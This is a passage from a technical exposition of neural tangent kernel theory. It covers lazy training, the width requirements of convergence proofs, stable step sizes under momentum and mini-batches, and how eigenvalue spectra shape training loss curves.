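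Multiplying the network's output by a constant α multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ falls as 1/α if the residual stays the same size. The weights need to move only 1/α as far for the same change in the predictions, and the Jacobian changes less over the shorter distance. Zhao bounds the distance by √λ_max ‖r_0‖/(αλ_min), where λ_min and λ_max bound the eigenvalues of the unscaled kernel throughout training, so a badly conditioned kernel requires a larger α.

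The kernel of the scaled network is α² times as large, so the step size must be divided by α² to keep the training speed the same. Chizat and colleagues instead divide the loss by α², which has the same effect. They prove that if the output starts at zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move a distance of order 1/α and the predictions stay within order 1/α of the linearised network's predictions. The bounds hold for all times if the network is smooth and K_0 is invertible.

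If the network's output doesn't start at zero, α also multiplies the random starting output, and the residual grows with α. One remedy is to train α(f − f_0) in place of αf, as *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) also does. Subtracting the starting function f_0 doesn't change the Jacobian. Another remedy is to create the hidden units in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so that their contributions cancel at the start.

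In the exactly solvable model, α and the width have interchangeable effects. If K is the kernel before scaling, including α replaces m by α²m in the formula for K_t², so one hidden unit with α = 10 has as stable a kernel as 100 units with α = 1. Large starting weights also lead to lazy training, provided that the starting output remains bounded, because multiplying all the weights by c in a ReLU network with q layers and no biases multiplies the output by c^q.

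Chizat and colleagues use this to explain why wide networks train lazily. If a two-layer network multiplies the sum over its m hidden units by a factor s(m), training becomes lazy as m grows, provided m·s(m) goes to infinity. The usual factor m^(-1/2) meets this condition, but 1/m does not. With 1/m, the network approaches the mean-field limit, in which the hidden weights move and the kernel changes even at infinite width. Large width is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lazy training.

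They also tested the output scale α on wide versions of two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. With α = 10⁷, the hidden units were active on the same inputs after training as before, as expected of a linearised network, but the classifiers were much less accurate than with ordinary training.

### The experiments of 2019

Lee and colleagues tested their theorem on networks of realistic size, with learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. In one experiment, they trained networks with three hidden ReLU layers on 128 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and varied the width m. After 131,072 steps, the relative change in the weights was proportional to 1/√m in the first and last layers. It was proportional to 1/m in the middle layers, because a middle layer has m² weights while the first and last layers each have a fixed multiple of m. The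 relative change in the NTK was also closer to 1/m, as Dyer and Gur-Ari's calculation predicts, than to the theorem's 1/√m.

A second experiment compared a network with its linearisation throughout training. The network had five hidden ReLU layers of width 2,048, and its task was to distinguish horses from planes in 256 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The linearised equations closely predicted the outputs for individual images and the loss on training and test data. The kernel computed from the network's own starting weights gave better predictions than the infinite-width kernel. The random starting kernel of a finite-width network differs from the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order 1/√m, which is larger than the kernel's change during training.

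The theory also predicts how much networks with different random starting weights should disagree. To check this, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples. The mean and the spread of their outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training. The spread differed visibly from what training only the output layer would give.

Their largest experiment went well beyond the conditions of the theorem. They trained a wide residual network, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using momentum and random batches of eight images. The network had 1,024 channels in every layer. They trained the linearised network in the same way, and its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to those of the original.

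When Lee and colleagues varied the training set from 32 to 4,096 examples, the final gap between a fully connected network and its linearisation grew with the size of the set. The gap shrank as the width grew, so a wider network can compensate for more data. This fits the theory, in which the width goes to infinity while the data set stays fixed. For a linearised network that starts at zero output, adding a training point usually increases the distance the weights must move and never reduces it.

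Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the linear regime. Their results show that networks of practical size can train in this regime when the width is large and the learning rate is small. The results don't establish that ordinary training stays in it, and the kernel often changes a great deal in practice.

### How wide the proofs require networks to be

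The convergence proofs require far greater widths than these experiments used. The theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³), where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and a step size of order λ_0/n². In the most favourable case, all the inputs are at right angles and λ_0 reaches its maximum of 0.5. For 1,000 training points, n⁶/λ_0⁴ is then 1.6 × 10¹⁹, before accounting for δ and the constants. For the 256 images in the horses-and-planes experiment, n⁶ alone is about 3 × 10¹⁴, whereas a width of 2,048 was enough for close agreement. Du and colleagues used only simple probability inequalities to keep the proof clean, and expected better ones to reduce the required width.

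Later proofs extended the result to deeper networks and lowered the required width. Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2019) proved convergence for networks with many layers, at widths that *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) describes as polynomial. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) treats deep ReLU networks of linear width. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) requires a width of order 1/λ_min², with a step size that doesn't shrink as the network widens. Such a bound still depends on the data, because adding training points can lower λ_min but never raise it.

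Proofs that don't keep the network near its linearisation can require less width, but their guarantees may be weaker. The theorem in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) can apply to a network with a single wide block near the output, and the step size need not shrink as the width grows. However, it only guarantees that training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss may not be. The NTK proofs guarantee that the training loss goes to zero.

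## How large can the step size be?

With a fixed kernel, one step of gradient descent turns the residual r into (I − ηK)r. The step therefore multiplies the component of the residual along the eigenvector v_i by

1 − ηλ_i.

After t steps the factor is (1 − ηλ_i)^t, which goes to zero only if 1 − ηλ_i lies strictly between −1 and 1. For a positive eigenvalue, this means η < 2/λ_i. All components share the same step size, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

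η < 2/λ_max.

Above this limit, each step overshoots the labels along v_1 by more than the previous error, so the error along v_1 changes sign and grows at every step, even while the other components shrink.

### Three step sizes that are easy to confuse

The literature gives three different values for the "right" step size. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi, 2022) shows how all three follow from the factor |1 − ηλ_i|.

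When η ≤ 1/λ_max, no factor is negative, so every component shrinks without changing sign. At η = 1/λ_max, the component along v_1 disappears in one step. With a larger η, that component alternates in sign.

The step size η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max) gives the fastest worst-case contraction. The slowest component always belongs to either λ_min or λ_max. Raising η speeds up the λ_min component, but beyond 1/λ_max it slows down the λ_max component. The two shrink equally fast at η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where each step multiplies their magnitudes by (λ_max − λ_min)/(λ_max + λ_min). The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires η to be below this same value. That condition is sufficient for their result, but training a linear model remains stable up to 2/λ_max.

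In the example of two unit inputs 60 degrees apart, the output-layer kernel has eigenvalues 0.8045 and 0.1955:

| Step size | Value | Factor for (1, 1) | Factor for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/λ_max | 1.243 | 0 | 0.757 |
| 2/(λ_min + λ_max) | 2.000 | −0.609 | 0.609 |
| 2/λ_max | 2.486 | −1 | 0.514 |
| Above the limit | 2.600 | −1.092 | 0.492 |

Reducing both components of the error to 1% of their starting size takes 17 steps at η = 1.243 and 10 steps at η = 2. At η = 2.486, the error shared by the two inputs changes sign at every step and never shrinks.

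At η = 2.6, with labels 1 and 0 and initial predictions of zero, training diverges even though the first step lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.36. The loss falls at first because the difference between the two errors shrinks quickly, but it is back above 0.5 by the fourth step and reaches about 1,600 after 50 steps. With labels 1 and −1, the residual has no component along (1, 1), so training would converge at this step size in exact arithmetic. On a computer, a rounding error along (1, 1) is enough to make it diverge.

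### The kernel and the Hessian

Optimisation textbooks state the same limit in terms of the weights: the step size must be below 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a linear model, the two statements are equivalent. The loss ½‖Ψa − y‖² has the Hessian ΨᵀΨ, with one row per weight, while K = ΨΨᵀ has one row per training point. If Kv = λv with λ > 0, then

ΨᵀΨ(Ψᵀv) = Ψᵀ(Kv) = λ(Ψᵀv).

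The vector Ψᵀv is not zero, because its squared length is vᵀKv = λ‖v‖². It is therefore an eigenvector of the Hessian with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in the other direction, so K and the Hessian share all their nonzero eigenvalues, and λ_max is the sharpness. If there are more weights than training points, the Hessian's remaining eigenvalues are zero, and the loss is flat along their eigenvectors.

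For a network with trained hidden layers, the Hessian has a second term:

JᵀJ + Σ_i r_i ∇²f(x_i).

The first term shares its nonzero eigenvalues with the NTK matrix. The first term divided by n is the Fisher information matrix that Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) analyse in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*. The second term vanishes when the network fits every label, and in the linear regime it is small throughout training. In the exactly solvable model with one training input and m linear hidden units, the eigenvalues of ∇²f are ±1/√m, so the sharpness differs from the kernel by at most |r|/√m, where r is the residual. With 10,000 hidden units and a residual of 1, the difference is at most 0.01.

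### Why one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest

The largest eigenvalue of K, λ_max, is the maximum of vᵀKv over all vectors v of length 1. When every entry of v is 1/√n, vᵀKv equals the sum of all entries of K divided by n, so λ_max is at least cn, where c is the average entry of K. The output-layer kernel of a ReLU network has no negative entries, so nothing cancels in the sum. For inputs of length 1, the eigenvalues add up to n/2, so λ_max is at least a fraction 2c of the total, however many training points there are.

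In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs at right angles to one another, the output-layer kernel matrix is

K = 0.3408 I + 0.1592 · 11ᵀ,

where 1 is the vector of 1,000 ones. The eigenvalues are 159.5 for equal errors on all points and 0.3408 for every other pattern, so the step size must stay below 2/159.5 = 0.0125. At η = 1/λ_max, the shared error disappears in one step, but the other components' squared error halves only every 162 steps. Raising η almost to the limit cuts this to 81 steps, so tuning the step size helps by no more than a factor of two.

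Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, traced this problem to inputs with a nonzero mean. They studied a single linear unit, whose Hessian for the average loss is the matrix of average products of its inputs. With N independent inputs of mean μ and variance v, and plenty of training data, one eigenvalue is Nμ² + v and all the others are v. Their companion paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, points out that this explains why networks with hyperbolic tangent units, whose activations can be negative, train faster than networks with logistic units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1.

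The output layer of a network is also a linear unit, with the hidden activations as its inputs. On an input of length 1, a ReLU unit with standard normal weights has an average activation of 1/√(2π) = 0.399. Its square, 0.1592, is the constant that appears in every entry of K. Subtracting 0.399 from every activation removes this constant and leaves K = 0.3408 I. All the eigenvalues are then equal, and one step of size 1/0.3408 = 2.93 fits every label. At finite width the eigenvalues spread around 0.3408, so one step leaves a small error.

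The exact mean of each hidden unit is rarely known, so in practice one would subtract its average over the training set. Le Cun and colleagues suggest keeping a running estimate of this average. With the exact training-set average subtracted, the features sum to zero over the training points, so an error that is equal on all points has an eigenvalue of zero, and training can't fit the average label. Subtracting the average label from every label before training solves this. A trained output bias would also work, but it adds 1 to every entry of K, which creates a new outlier eigenvalue of about 1,000 in the example unless the bias has its own smaller step size.

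The same outlier appears in deep networks with all layers trained. *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) shows that for wide random networks and Gaussian inputs, the Hessian's top eigenvector points along the average gradient of the output over the training set. Subtracting the average output from every prediction makes this average gradient zero. This greatly reduces the largest eigenvalue if the number of training points grows in proportion to the width.

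Batch normalisation in the last layer does this subtraction and also divides by the standard deviation, but the division changes the eigenvalues only by a constant factor. Batch normalisation in only the middle layers doesn't remove the outlier if the activation function is never negative, because the last hidden layer's activations still have a positive mean. Layer normalisation doesn't remove the outlier either, because it averages over the units in a layer rather than over the training inputs.

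Karakida and colleagues tested this on ReLU networks with two hidden layers and 1,000 training inputs. Without normalisation, sufficiently wide networks diverged when the step size exceeded 2/λ_max, with λ_max computed at the start of training. Subtracting the mean output let the networks train with larger steps, and the usable range no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

### Data, width and scaling

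Because λ_max is at least cn, the step-size limit for the total loss falls roughly as 1/n as the data set grows, while the limit for the average loss stays about the same. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) therefore uses a step size of order n/λ_max when it discretizes gradient flow for the average loss.

The effect of width on the largest stable step depends on the parameterisation. With the factor m^(-1/2) in the network's formula, the largest stable step approaches a constant as the width m grows. In the conventional parameterisation, the output-layer kernel is m times as large, so with 10,000 hidden units the limit in the 1,000-point example falls from 0.0125 to 0.00000125. The function changes in the same way at either limit because the product ηK is the same.

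Karakida and colleagues find that λ_max grows in proportion to the width because they use the conventional parameterisation. Their formula adds one average diagonal entry of the kernel matrix to n − 1 average off-diagonal entries, then divides by n because the loss is an average. Before that division, the sum gives the outlier in the example, 0.5 + 999 × 0.1592 = 159.5.

The limit also depends on the scale of the data. Doubling the length of every input multiplies the output-layer kernel by four and divides the limit by four. The scale of the loss has a similar effect. In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) train a network with 763 weights on 2,968 synthetic measurements of the proton's structure, by plain gradient descent with a step size of 10⁻⁶. Their loss weights each squared error by the inverse of its experimental variance, so halving all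 the uncertainties would make every eigenvalue four times as large.

Training more layers adds a positive semidefinite matrix to K, so it cannot raise the step-size limit. In the two-point example, training the hidden layer as well lowers the limit from 2.49 to 1.36. For the 1,000 inputs at right angles, the limit hardly changes, because the hidden-layer kernel is zero between different inputs and adds only 0.5 to every eigenvalue. The top eigenvalue rises from 159.5 to 160, while the others rise from 0.34 to 0.84. At η = 1/λ_max, the squared error along the eigenvectors with these smaller eigenvalues halves every 66 steps instead of every 162.

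The example resembles the case of random inputs in high dimensions, which are nearly at right angles to one another. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, use this fact to predict the largest usable step size from a single kernel value. In terms of the total loss, their prediction is 2/(nk), where k is the kernel between two inputs at right angles. For the example, this gives 0.0126, and the exact value is 0.0125.

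Yang and Salman then searched for the largest step size at which training did not diverge, using networks with various depths, activation functions and starting weights. They used three kinds of random inputs as well as images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they centred and scaled to equal length. When they trained only the last layer, the prediction was highly accurate. When they trained all the layers, it correlated strongly with the measured value but was usually too low, particularly for deep networks. They expected it to be too low because a step can take a network out of the linear regime without making training diverge. The prediction was less accurate when they preprocessed the images in other ways.

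### Estimating the largest eigenvalue

Power iteration finds λ_max without computing the other eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector v of length 1, computes Kv, takes the length of Kv as the estimate, rescales Kv to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication enlarges the component along v_1 relative to the others. For the two-point kernel, starting from (1, 0), the successive estimates are 0.585, 0.783, 0.803 and 0.804. The method converges faster when λ_max is far larger than the other eigenvalues, as it is for the 1,000-point kernel, where two multiplications usually bring the estimate within 1% of λ_max.

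The estimate never exceeds λ_max, so 2 divided by the estimate can exceed the true limit, and a safety margin is needed. A cruder but safe bound uses the sum of the eigenvalues, which λ_max cannot exceed. For unit inputs and the output-layer kernel, this sum is n/2, so any step size below 4/n is stable. With 1,000 points, the bound is 0.004, about a third of the actual limit in the example.

One can apply power iteration to a large network's Hessian without writing the matrix down. In *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter compute the gradient at the current weights and again after a small move along a vector u. The difference between the gradients, divided by the size of the move, approximates the Hessian times u. About ten iterations usually give a good estimate, but each requires two gradients over the whole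 training set. To save time, LeCun and his coauthors replace the full gradients with a running average over single examples.

Both versions came within 1% of the eigenvalue of the full Hessian on a convolutional network with 1,278 free parameters for handwritten digits. With 1,000 training examples, the running-average estimate was accurate to 10% in fewer than 200 presentations. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter recommend η = 1/λ_max, half the limit, as a safe choice close to the optimum. In their experiments with single-example updates, this rate was close to the best over the first five passes through the data.

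### Momentum

Gradient descent with momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one. For a linear model, the component c_t of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ then follows

c_{t+1} = (1 + β − ηλ)c_t − βc_{t−1}.

Trying solutions of the form z^t gives the equation z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0. For β between 0 and 1, both roots have size below 1 exactly when 0 < ηλ < 2 + 2β. The limit is therefore

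η < (2 + 2β)/λ_max.

With the common choice β = 0.9, the limit with momentum is 3.8/λ_max, almost twice the limit without it. In the two-point example, η = 2.6 is now stable, but both components shrink by only about 5% per step, which is much slower than plain gradient descent with η = 2.

Momentum is more useful when the eigenvalues are far apart. A component with a small eigenvalue shrinks as if the step size were η/(1 − β), which is ten times η when β = 0.9. In the 1,000-point example, with the best combination of β = 0.83 and η = 0.0229, the squared error eventually halves about every four steps, instead of every 81 without momentum.

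Nesterov momentum evaluates the gradient after adding a fraction β of the previous step. This lowers the largest stable step size, whereas standard momentum raises it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) prove in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training with Nesterov momentum diverges on a quadratic loss if η exceeds (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)λ_max). For β = 0.9 this limit is 1.36/λ_max, compared with 2/λ_max without momentum.

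Karakida and colleagues tested the limit for ordinary momentum with β = 0.9. They trained networks with three hidden layers at many combinations of width and step size, using linear, ReLU and hyperbolic tangent units. On 100 artificial examples, training diverged above the limit calculated from the variances of the starting weights. Some narrow networks also diverged below it, but this became rarer as width grew. On MNIST, with random batches of 500 images, the formula again separated usable step sizes from those at which training diverged.

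### Mini-batches

When each step uses a random batch of B training points, the sum of the batch's gradients, multiplied by n/B, equals the gradient of the total loss only on average. The random error is proportional to the residuals, and it spreads error from one component to the others. Training can therefore diverge even if every factor 1 − ηλ_i is between −1 and 1.

Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, compare their results with a standard criterion for the expected squared error. With ηλ_max < 2, it shrinks to zero only if

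Σ_i ηλ_i/(2 − ηλ_i) < B.

For small batches, this is approximately η < 2B/Σ_i λ_i, so doubling the batch doubles the largest stable step. For large batches, only the term with λ_max matters, and the limit approaches 2/λ_max. In the 1,000-point example, the criterion gives these limits:

| Batch size | Uncentred activations | Centred activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 0.0112 | 0.058 |
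| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.53 |
| Full gradient | 0.0125 | 5.87 |

Without centring, a batch of ten already allows almost the full-gradient step, because the outlier is the main constraint. With a batch of 500, the limit is only 0.2% below the full-gradient limit, which may be why a formula for full gradients worked for batches of 500 MNIST images. With centred activations, the limit keeps rising up to much larger batch sizes. Lavie and colleagues find the same pattern in random-feature models whose eigenvalues follow a power law, where the gains level off at larger batches when the spectrum is flatter.

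Normalised gradient descent divides each gradient by its length. As the gradient shrinks during training, the effective step size grows, which speeds up learning at first. In models with more features than input dimensions, the effective step size stops growing at a stability limit and stays there, so normalisation can't keep accelerating training. This limit is 2/λ_max for large batches and depends on the sampling noise for smaller ones.

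### Logistic loss

Logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes, with predicted probability p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−f_i)). Its second derivative with respect to f_i is p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/4. For a linear model, the Hessian is ΨᵀDΨ, where D is the diagonal matrix of these second derivatives, so its largest eigenvalue is at most λ_max/4. Any step size below 8/λ_max therefore lowers the loss at every step until the gradient is zero. In the two-point example, this guarantee holds up to η = 9.9, compared with 2.49 for squared loss.

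A step size above 8/λ_max doesn't cause the exponential growth that occurs with squared loss. The gradient at each training point is never larger than 1, so a single step can change the predictions only by a limited amount. The curvature also falls as the classifier becomes more confident. When all the probabilities are 0.01 or 0.99, it is about 1/25 of its value at 0.5. Cohen and colleagues observed this fall in a network with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy loss. The sharpness dropped near the end of training, although the largest eigenvalue of the NTK was still rising. The sharpness for this loss therefore can't be calculated from λ_max alone.

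### Schedules that exceed the bound

The bound 2/λ_max applies when every step has the same size. With step sizes η_1, …, η_T, training multiplies the component along v_i by

(1 − η_1λ_i)(1 − η_2λ_i)…(1 − η_Tλ_i),

and only the product has to be small. The 1,000-point kernel has just two distinct eigenvalues, so two steps are enough. A step of 1/159.5 removes the error shared by all points, and a step of 1/0.3408 = 2.93 removes everything else. The second step is 234 times the limit for a constant step size.

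This trick requires knowing every eigenvalue. Chebyshev steps require only λ_min and λ_max. The product above is a polynomial in λ_i that equals 1 at zero, and among all such polynomials of degree T, a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial has the smallest maximum size between λ_min and λ_max. The step sizes are the reciprocals of its roots:

1/η_t = (λ_max + λ_min)/2 + ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) cos((2t − 1)π/(2T)).

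For the two-point kernel and T = 2, the Chebyshev steps are 1.40 and 3.51. The second exceeds the constant-step limit of 2.49, but the two steps together reduce both components to 23% of their starting size, whereas two steps of the best constant size leave 37%. The advantage grows when the eigenvalues are far apart. For any kernel with eigenvalues between 0.3408 and 159.5, 50 Chebyshev steps reduce every component to at most 2% of its starting size, whereas 50 steps of the best constant size leave 81% of the slowest component. Half of the Chebyshev steps exceed the constant-step limit, and the largest is about 2.6.

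In exact arithmetic, the order of the steps affects the intermediate errors but not the final result. If the step of 2.93 comes first in the two-step schedule, it multiplies the shared error by −467 before the next step removes it. A linear model recovers from this, apart from rounding errors. In a network with trained hidden layers, such a large jump can change the kernel, so the schedule no longer matches its eigenvalues.

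## How fast does the training risk fall?

With a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues of K and the starting residual determine the whole training curve. Let v_i be the eigenvectors of K, scaled to length 1, and let c_i = v_i·r_0 be the component of the starting residual along v_i. Each step multiplies this component by 1 − ηλ_i, and the squared components add up to the squared length of the residual, so the loss after t steps is

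L(t) = ½ Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) c_i².

The eigenvalue λ_i sets a speed, and c_i² is the amount of error that disappears at that speed. When every ηλ_i is small, 1 − ηλ_i is close to exp(−ηλ_i), which gives

L(t) ≈ ½ Σ_i exp(−2ηλ_i t) c_i².

In the two-point example, the output-layer eigenvalues are 0.8045 for equal errors and 0.1955 for opposite errors. With η = 1 and a start at zero output, the loss depends strongly on the labels:

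| Steps | Labels (1, 1) | Labels (1, −1) | Labels (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.647 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.419 | 0.105 |
| 8 | < 0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.0077 |
| 11 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0021 |

The loss falls below 0.01 in 2 steps for the labels (1, 1) and in 11 steps for (1, −1). The labels (1, 0) contain both patterns in equal parts. The first step removes two-thirds of their loss, but once the (1, 1) part of the error is gone, each step removes only about a third of what remains. In any sum of this form, no step removes a larger fraction of the remaining loss than the step before it.

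### The worst-case bound

Convergence proofs usually replace all the speeds by the slowest one. If η is at most 1/λ_max, no factor is larger than 1 − ηλ_min, so

L(t) ≤ (1 − ηλ_min)^(2t) L(0).

At η = 1/λ_max, this bound guarantees that the loss falls to 1% of its starting value within about 2.3 λ_max/λ_min steps. For the 1,000 orthogonal inputs, whose output-layer eigenvalues are 159.5 and 0.3408, that is about 1,080 steps, though a single step is enough if all the labels are equal. The bound is exact only when the residual lies entirely along eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalue.

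On real data the bound is much worse, because the two most similar training inputs can make λ_min tiny. If x and x' are unit inputs at an angle θ, the unit vector v with equal and opposite errors on those two points and zeros elsewhere satisfies vᵀKv = k(x, x) − k(x, x'). λ_min cannot exceed this value, which is about θ²/4 for the output-layer kernel when θ is small.

Suppose we replace one of the 1,000 inputs with a near-copy of another, one degree away from it and still at right angles to the rest. Then λ_min is only 0.000076, while λ_max hardly changes, so the bound allows the loss to take more than 700,000 steps to halve. But the small eigenvalue applies to only one pattern, the difference between the predictions for the two nearly identical inputs. If their labels are equal and the network starts at zero output, the residual doesn't contain this pattern, so the pattern has no effect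 on training.

### Why random labels take longer

Zhang and colleagues (2017) observed that networks can fit randomly assigned labels but need more steps than with the true labels. The λ_min bound cannot explain this, since it is the same for both. Arora and colleagues explained it with the mode-by-mode formula. They proved that if gradient descent trains only the hidden layer of a wide two-layer ReLU network, the length of the residual stays within a chosen error ε of the formula's value. Their theorem requires small starting weights, so that the output starts near zero and c_i is nearly −v_i·y. It also requires a step size of order λ_min/n² and a width of at least order n⁸/λ_min⁴. If gradient descent trains only the output layer, the formula is exact without any of these conditions.

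If each label is +1 or −1 at random, c_i² averages 1 for every eigenvector, so random labels spread the error evenly over fast and slow patterns on average. In the 1,000-point example, the fast pattern then accounts for an average of only 0.1% of the loss, compared with all of it when the labels are equal.

Arora and colleagues computed the components for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels had large components along the top eigenvectors, while the components of random labels were close to uniform. Gradient descent was faster on the true labels, as the formula predicts. It was slowest on artificial labels that lay entirely along the eigenvector of λ_min.

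From zero output, a small step lowers the loss by about η yᵀKy = η Σ_i λ_i(v_i·y)², so yᵀKy measures how fast training starts. For labels of +1 and −1, yᵀKy is the sum of the kernel values over pairs with the same label minus the sum over pairs with different labels. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a normalised version for the output-layer kernel. This version is high when hidden activations are more similar within a class than between classes.

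Alignment can also develop during training, before the kernel settles. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) reports that, in fits of the proton's internal structure, the target function lay entirely within the span of the NTK's first four eigenvectors by the time lazy training began.

### A scaling law for the components

In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu measured how quickly the components shrink along the spectrum. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10: a five-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with five hidden layers of width 512. At several points during training, they computed the NTK matrix and its eigenvectors on batches of 100 images and averaged over 500 batches. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, they found

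(v_i·y)² ∝ λ_i² and (v_i·r)² ∝ λ_i.

A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller thus has a squared label component 10,000 times smaller and a squared residual component 100 times smaller. The same relations appeared on several other image data sets. The batches were small because tiny eigenvalues are hard to compute accurately, so the matrices tested were far smaller than the one for the full training set.

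The case of two similar inputs suggests a possible source of the exponent 2. If the true labels vary smoothly with the input, the labels of two inputs at a small angle θ differ by at most a multiple of θ. Their squared component along the pattern of opposite errors is then at most a multiple of θ². This is only an upper limit, because two inputs with identical labels have no such component. For a ReLU network with all layers trained, the eigenvalue λ of this pattern is proportional to θ, which suggests the λ² law. For the output-layer kernel, the eigenvalue is about θ²/4, so the same argument gives a squared label component of at most a multiple of λ.

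The explanation for the residual is weaker. Marreddy and Liu point out that a randomly initialised network is also a fairly smooth function of its input, but this doesn't explain why the exponent is 1 instead of 2. Since the initial residual is r_0 = f_0 − y, the different exponent at the start of training must come from the random starting output f_0.

Setting c_i² = cλ_i in the loss formula, with c a constant, gives their estimate:

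L(t) ≈ (c/2) tr[(I − ηK)^(2t) K],

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The starting loss fixes c. Marreddy and Liu tested the estimate by training the convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 200 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The trace, computed from the kernel at the start of training, closely followed the measured curve. The λ_min bound stayed almost flat. Tests with the fully connected network on four data sets gave similar results.

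The theorem bounds the loss from above and below by multiples of the trace, up to a small error. It assumes that the residual law holds, within a constant factor, for every eigenvalue at the start of training. It also assumes a sufficiently small step size and a network that is smooth in its weights, which excludes the ReLU networks in the experiments.

λ_min no longer determines the speed, but it still determines the required width. A width of order 1/λ_min² is enough to prove convergence at the slow worst-case rate, but the new estimate needs a power of 1/λ_min whose exponent grows with depth. With five hidden layers, the exponent is 34.

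The estimate applies only when the kernel stays nearly constant during training. It depends on the labels only through the starting loss, so it cannot by itself distinguish true labels from random ones. The exact formula can distinguish them if the components c_i are computed.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

Each component of the error decays exponentially, but measured loss curves often look like power laws, which are straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. A power law arises when many components decay at widely different speeds. Suppose that

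λ_i = Λ i^(−a) and c_i² = C i^(−b), with b > 1.

After t steps, the components with 2ηλ_i t well above 1 have almost disappeared, and those with 2ηλ_i t well below 1 have hardly changed. The boundary lies at i* = (2ηΛt)^(1/a). The remaining loss is roughly half the sum of C i^(−b) over all i beyond i*, which is proportional to i*^(1−b). Therefore

L(t) ∝ (ηt)^(−(b−1)/a).

Replacing the sum over i by an integral also gives the constant:

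L(t) ≈ (C/2a) Γ((b−1)/a) (2ηΛt)^(−(b−1)/a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

For example, with 10,000 components, a = b = 2, Λ = 1 and η = 1, the exponent is −½, so reducing the loss tenfold takes 100 times as many steps. The table shows the fraction of the loss that remains in this example, the fraction that remains for random labels on the same kernel, and the worst-case bound.

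| Steps | c_i² falling as 1/i² | Random labels | λ_min bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8% | 99.8% | 99.9998% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 97.5% | 99.98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 77% | 98% |

The power law ends when the slowest component starts to decay, here after about 50 million steps. From then on the loss falls exponentially, at the rate in the λ_min bound. Random labels correspond to b = 0, so the power law doesn't apply to them. Because most of their error lies in slow components, the loss stays nearly flat for a long time.

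Marreddy and Liu's residual law is the case b = a. The loss then falls as (ηt)^(−(a−1)/a), and the number of steps to reach a loss ε grows as ε^(−a/(a−1)). This growth rate matches, up to a logarithmic factor, their bound on training time for power-law eigenvalues.

Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, derived the exponents for a wide two-layer ReLU network instead of assuming them. They treated the training set as so large that it fills a smooth distribution in d dimensions. The eigenvalues then have a = 1 + 1/d, because the NTK has a kink where its two inputs coincide, and the kink controls the small eigenvalues. The exponent b depends on how smooth the target is:

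| Target | b − 1 | Loss falls as | Steps for a tenfold reduction, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inside a region, 0 outside | 1/d | t^(−1/(d+1)) | 1,000 times as many |
| Output of a random wide ReLU network | 3/d | t^(−3/(d+1)) | 10 times as many |

A sharp boundary between classes is slow to learn because it has large components along many slow eigenvectors. Velikanov and Yarotsky checked the exponents on networks of width 3,000, with 10,000 data points drawn from mixtures of Gaussians in two and four dimensions. The measured losses, eigenvalues and components followed the predicted power laws.

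For more realistic data, the power laws are an empirical assumption. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) adopts them because earlier studies found power-law spectra in the NTKs of realistic data sets. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (De Sa, Ahle and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to stochastic gradient descent and shows that the same spectral exponents govern its speed.

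### Which patterns disappear first

For high-dimensional inputs, the fastest patterns are often very simple functions. The output-layer kernel for unit inputs has the expansion

k(x, x') = 0.159 + 0.25 (x·x') + 0.080 (x·x')² + …

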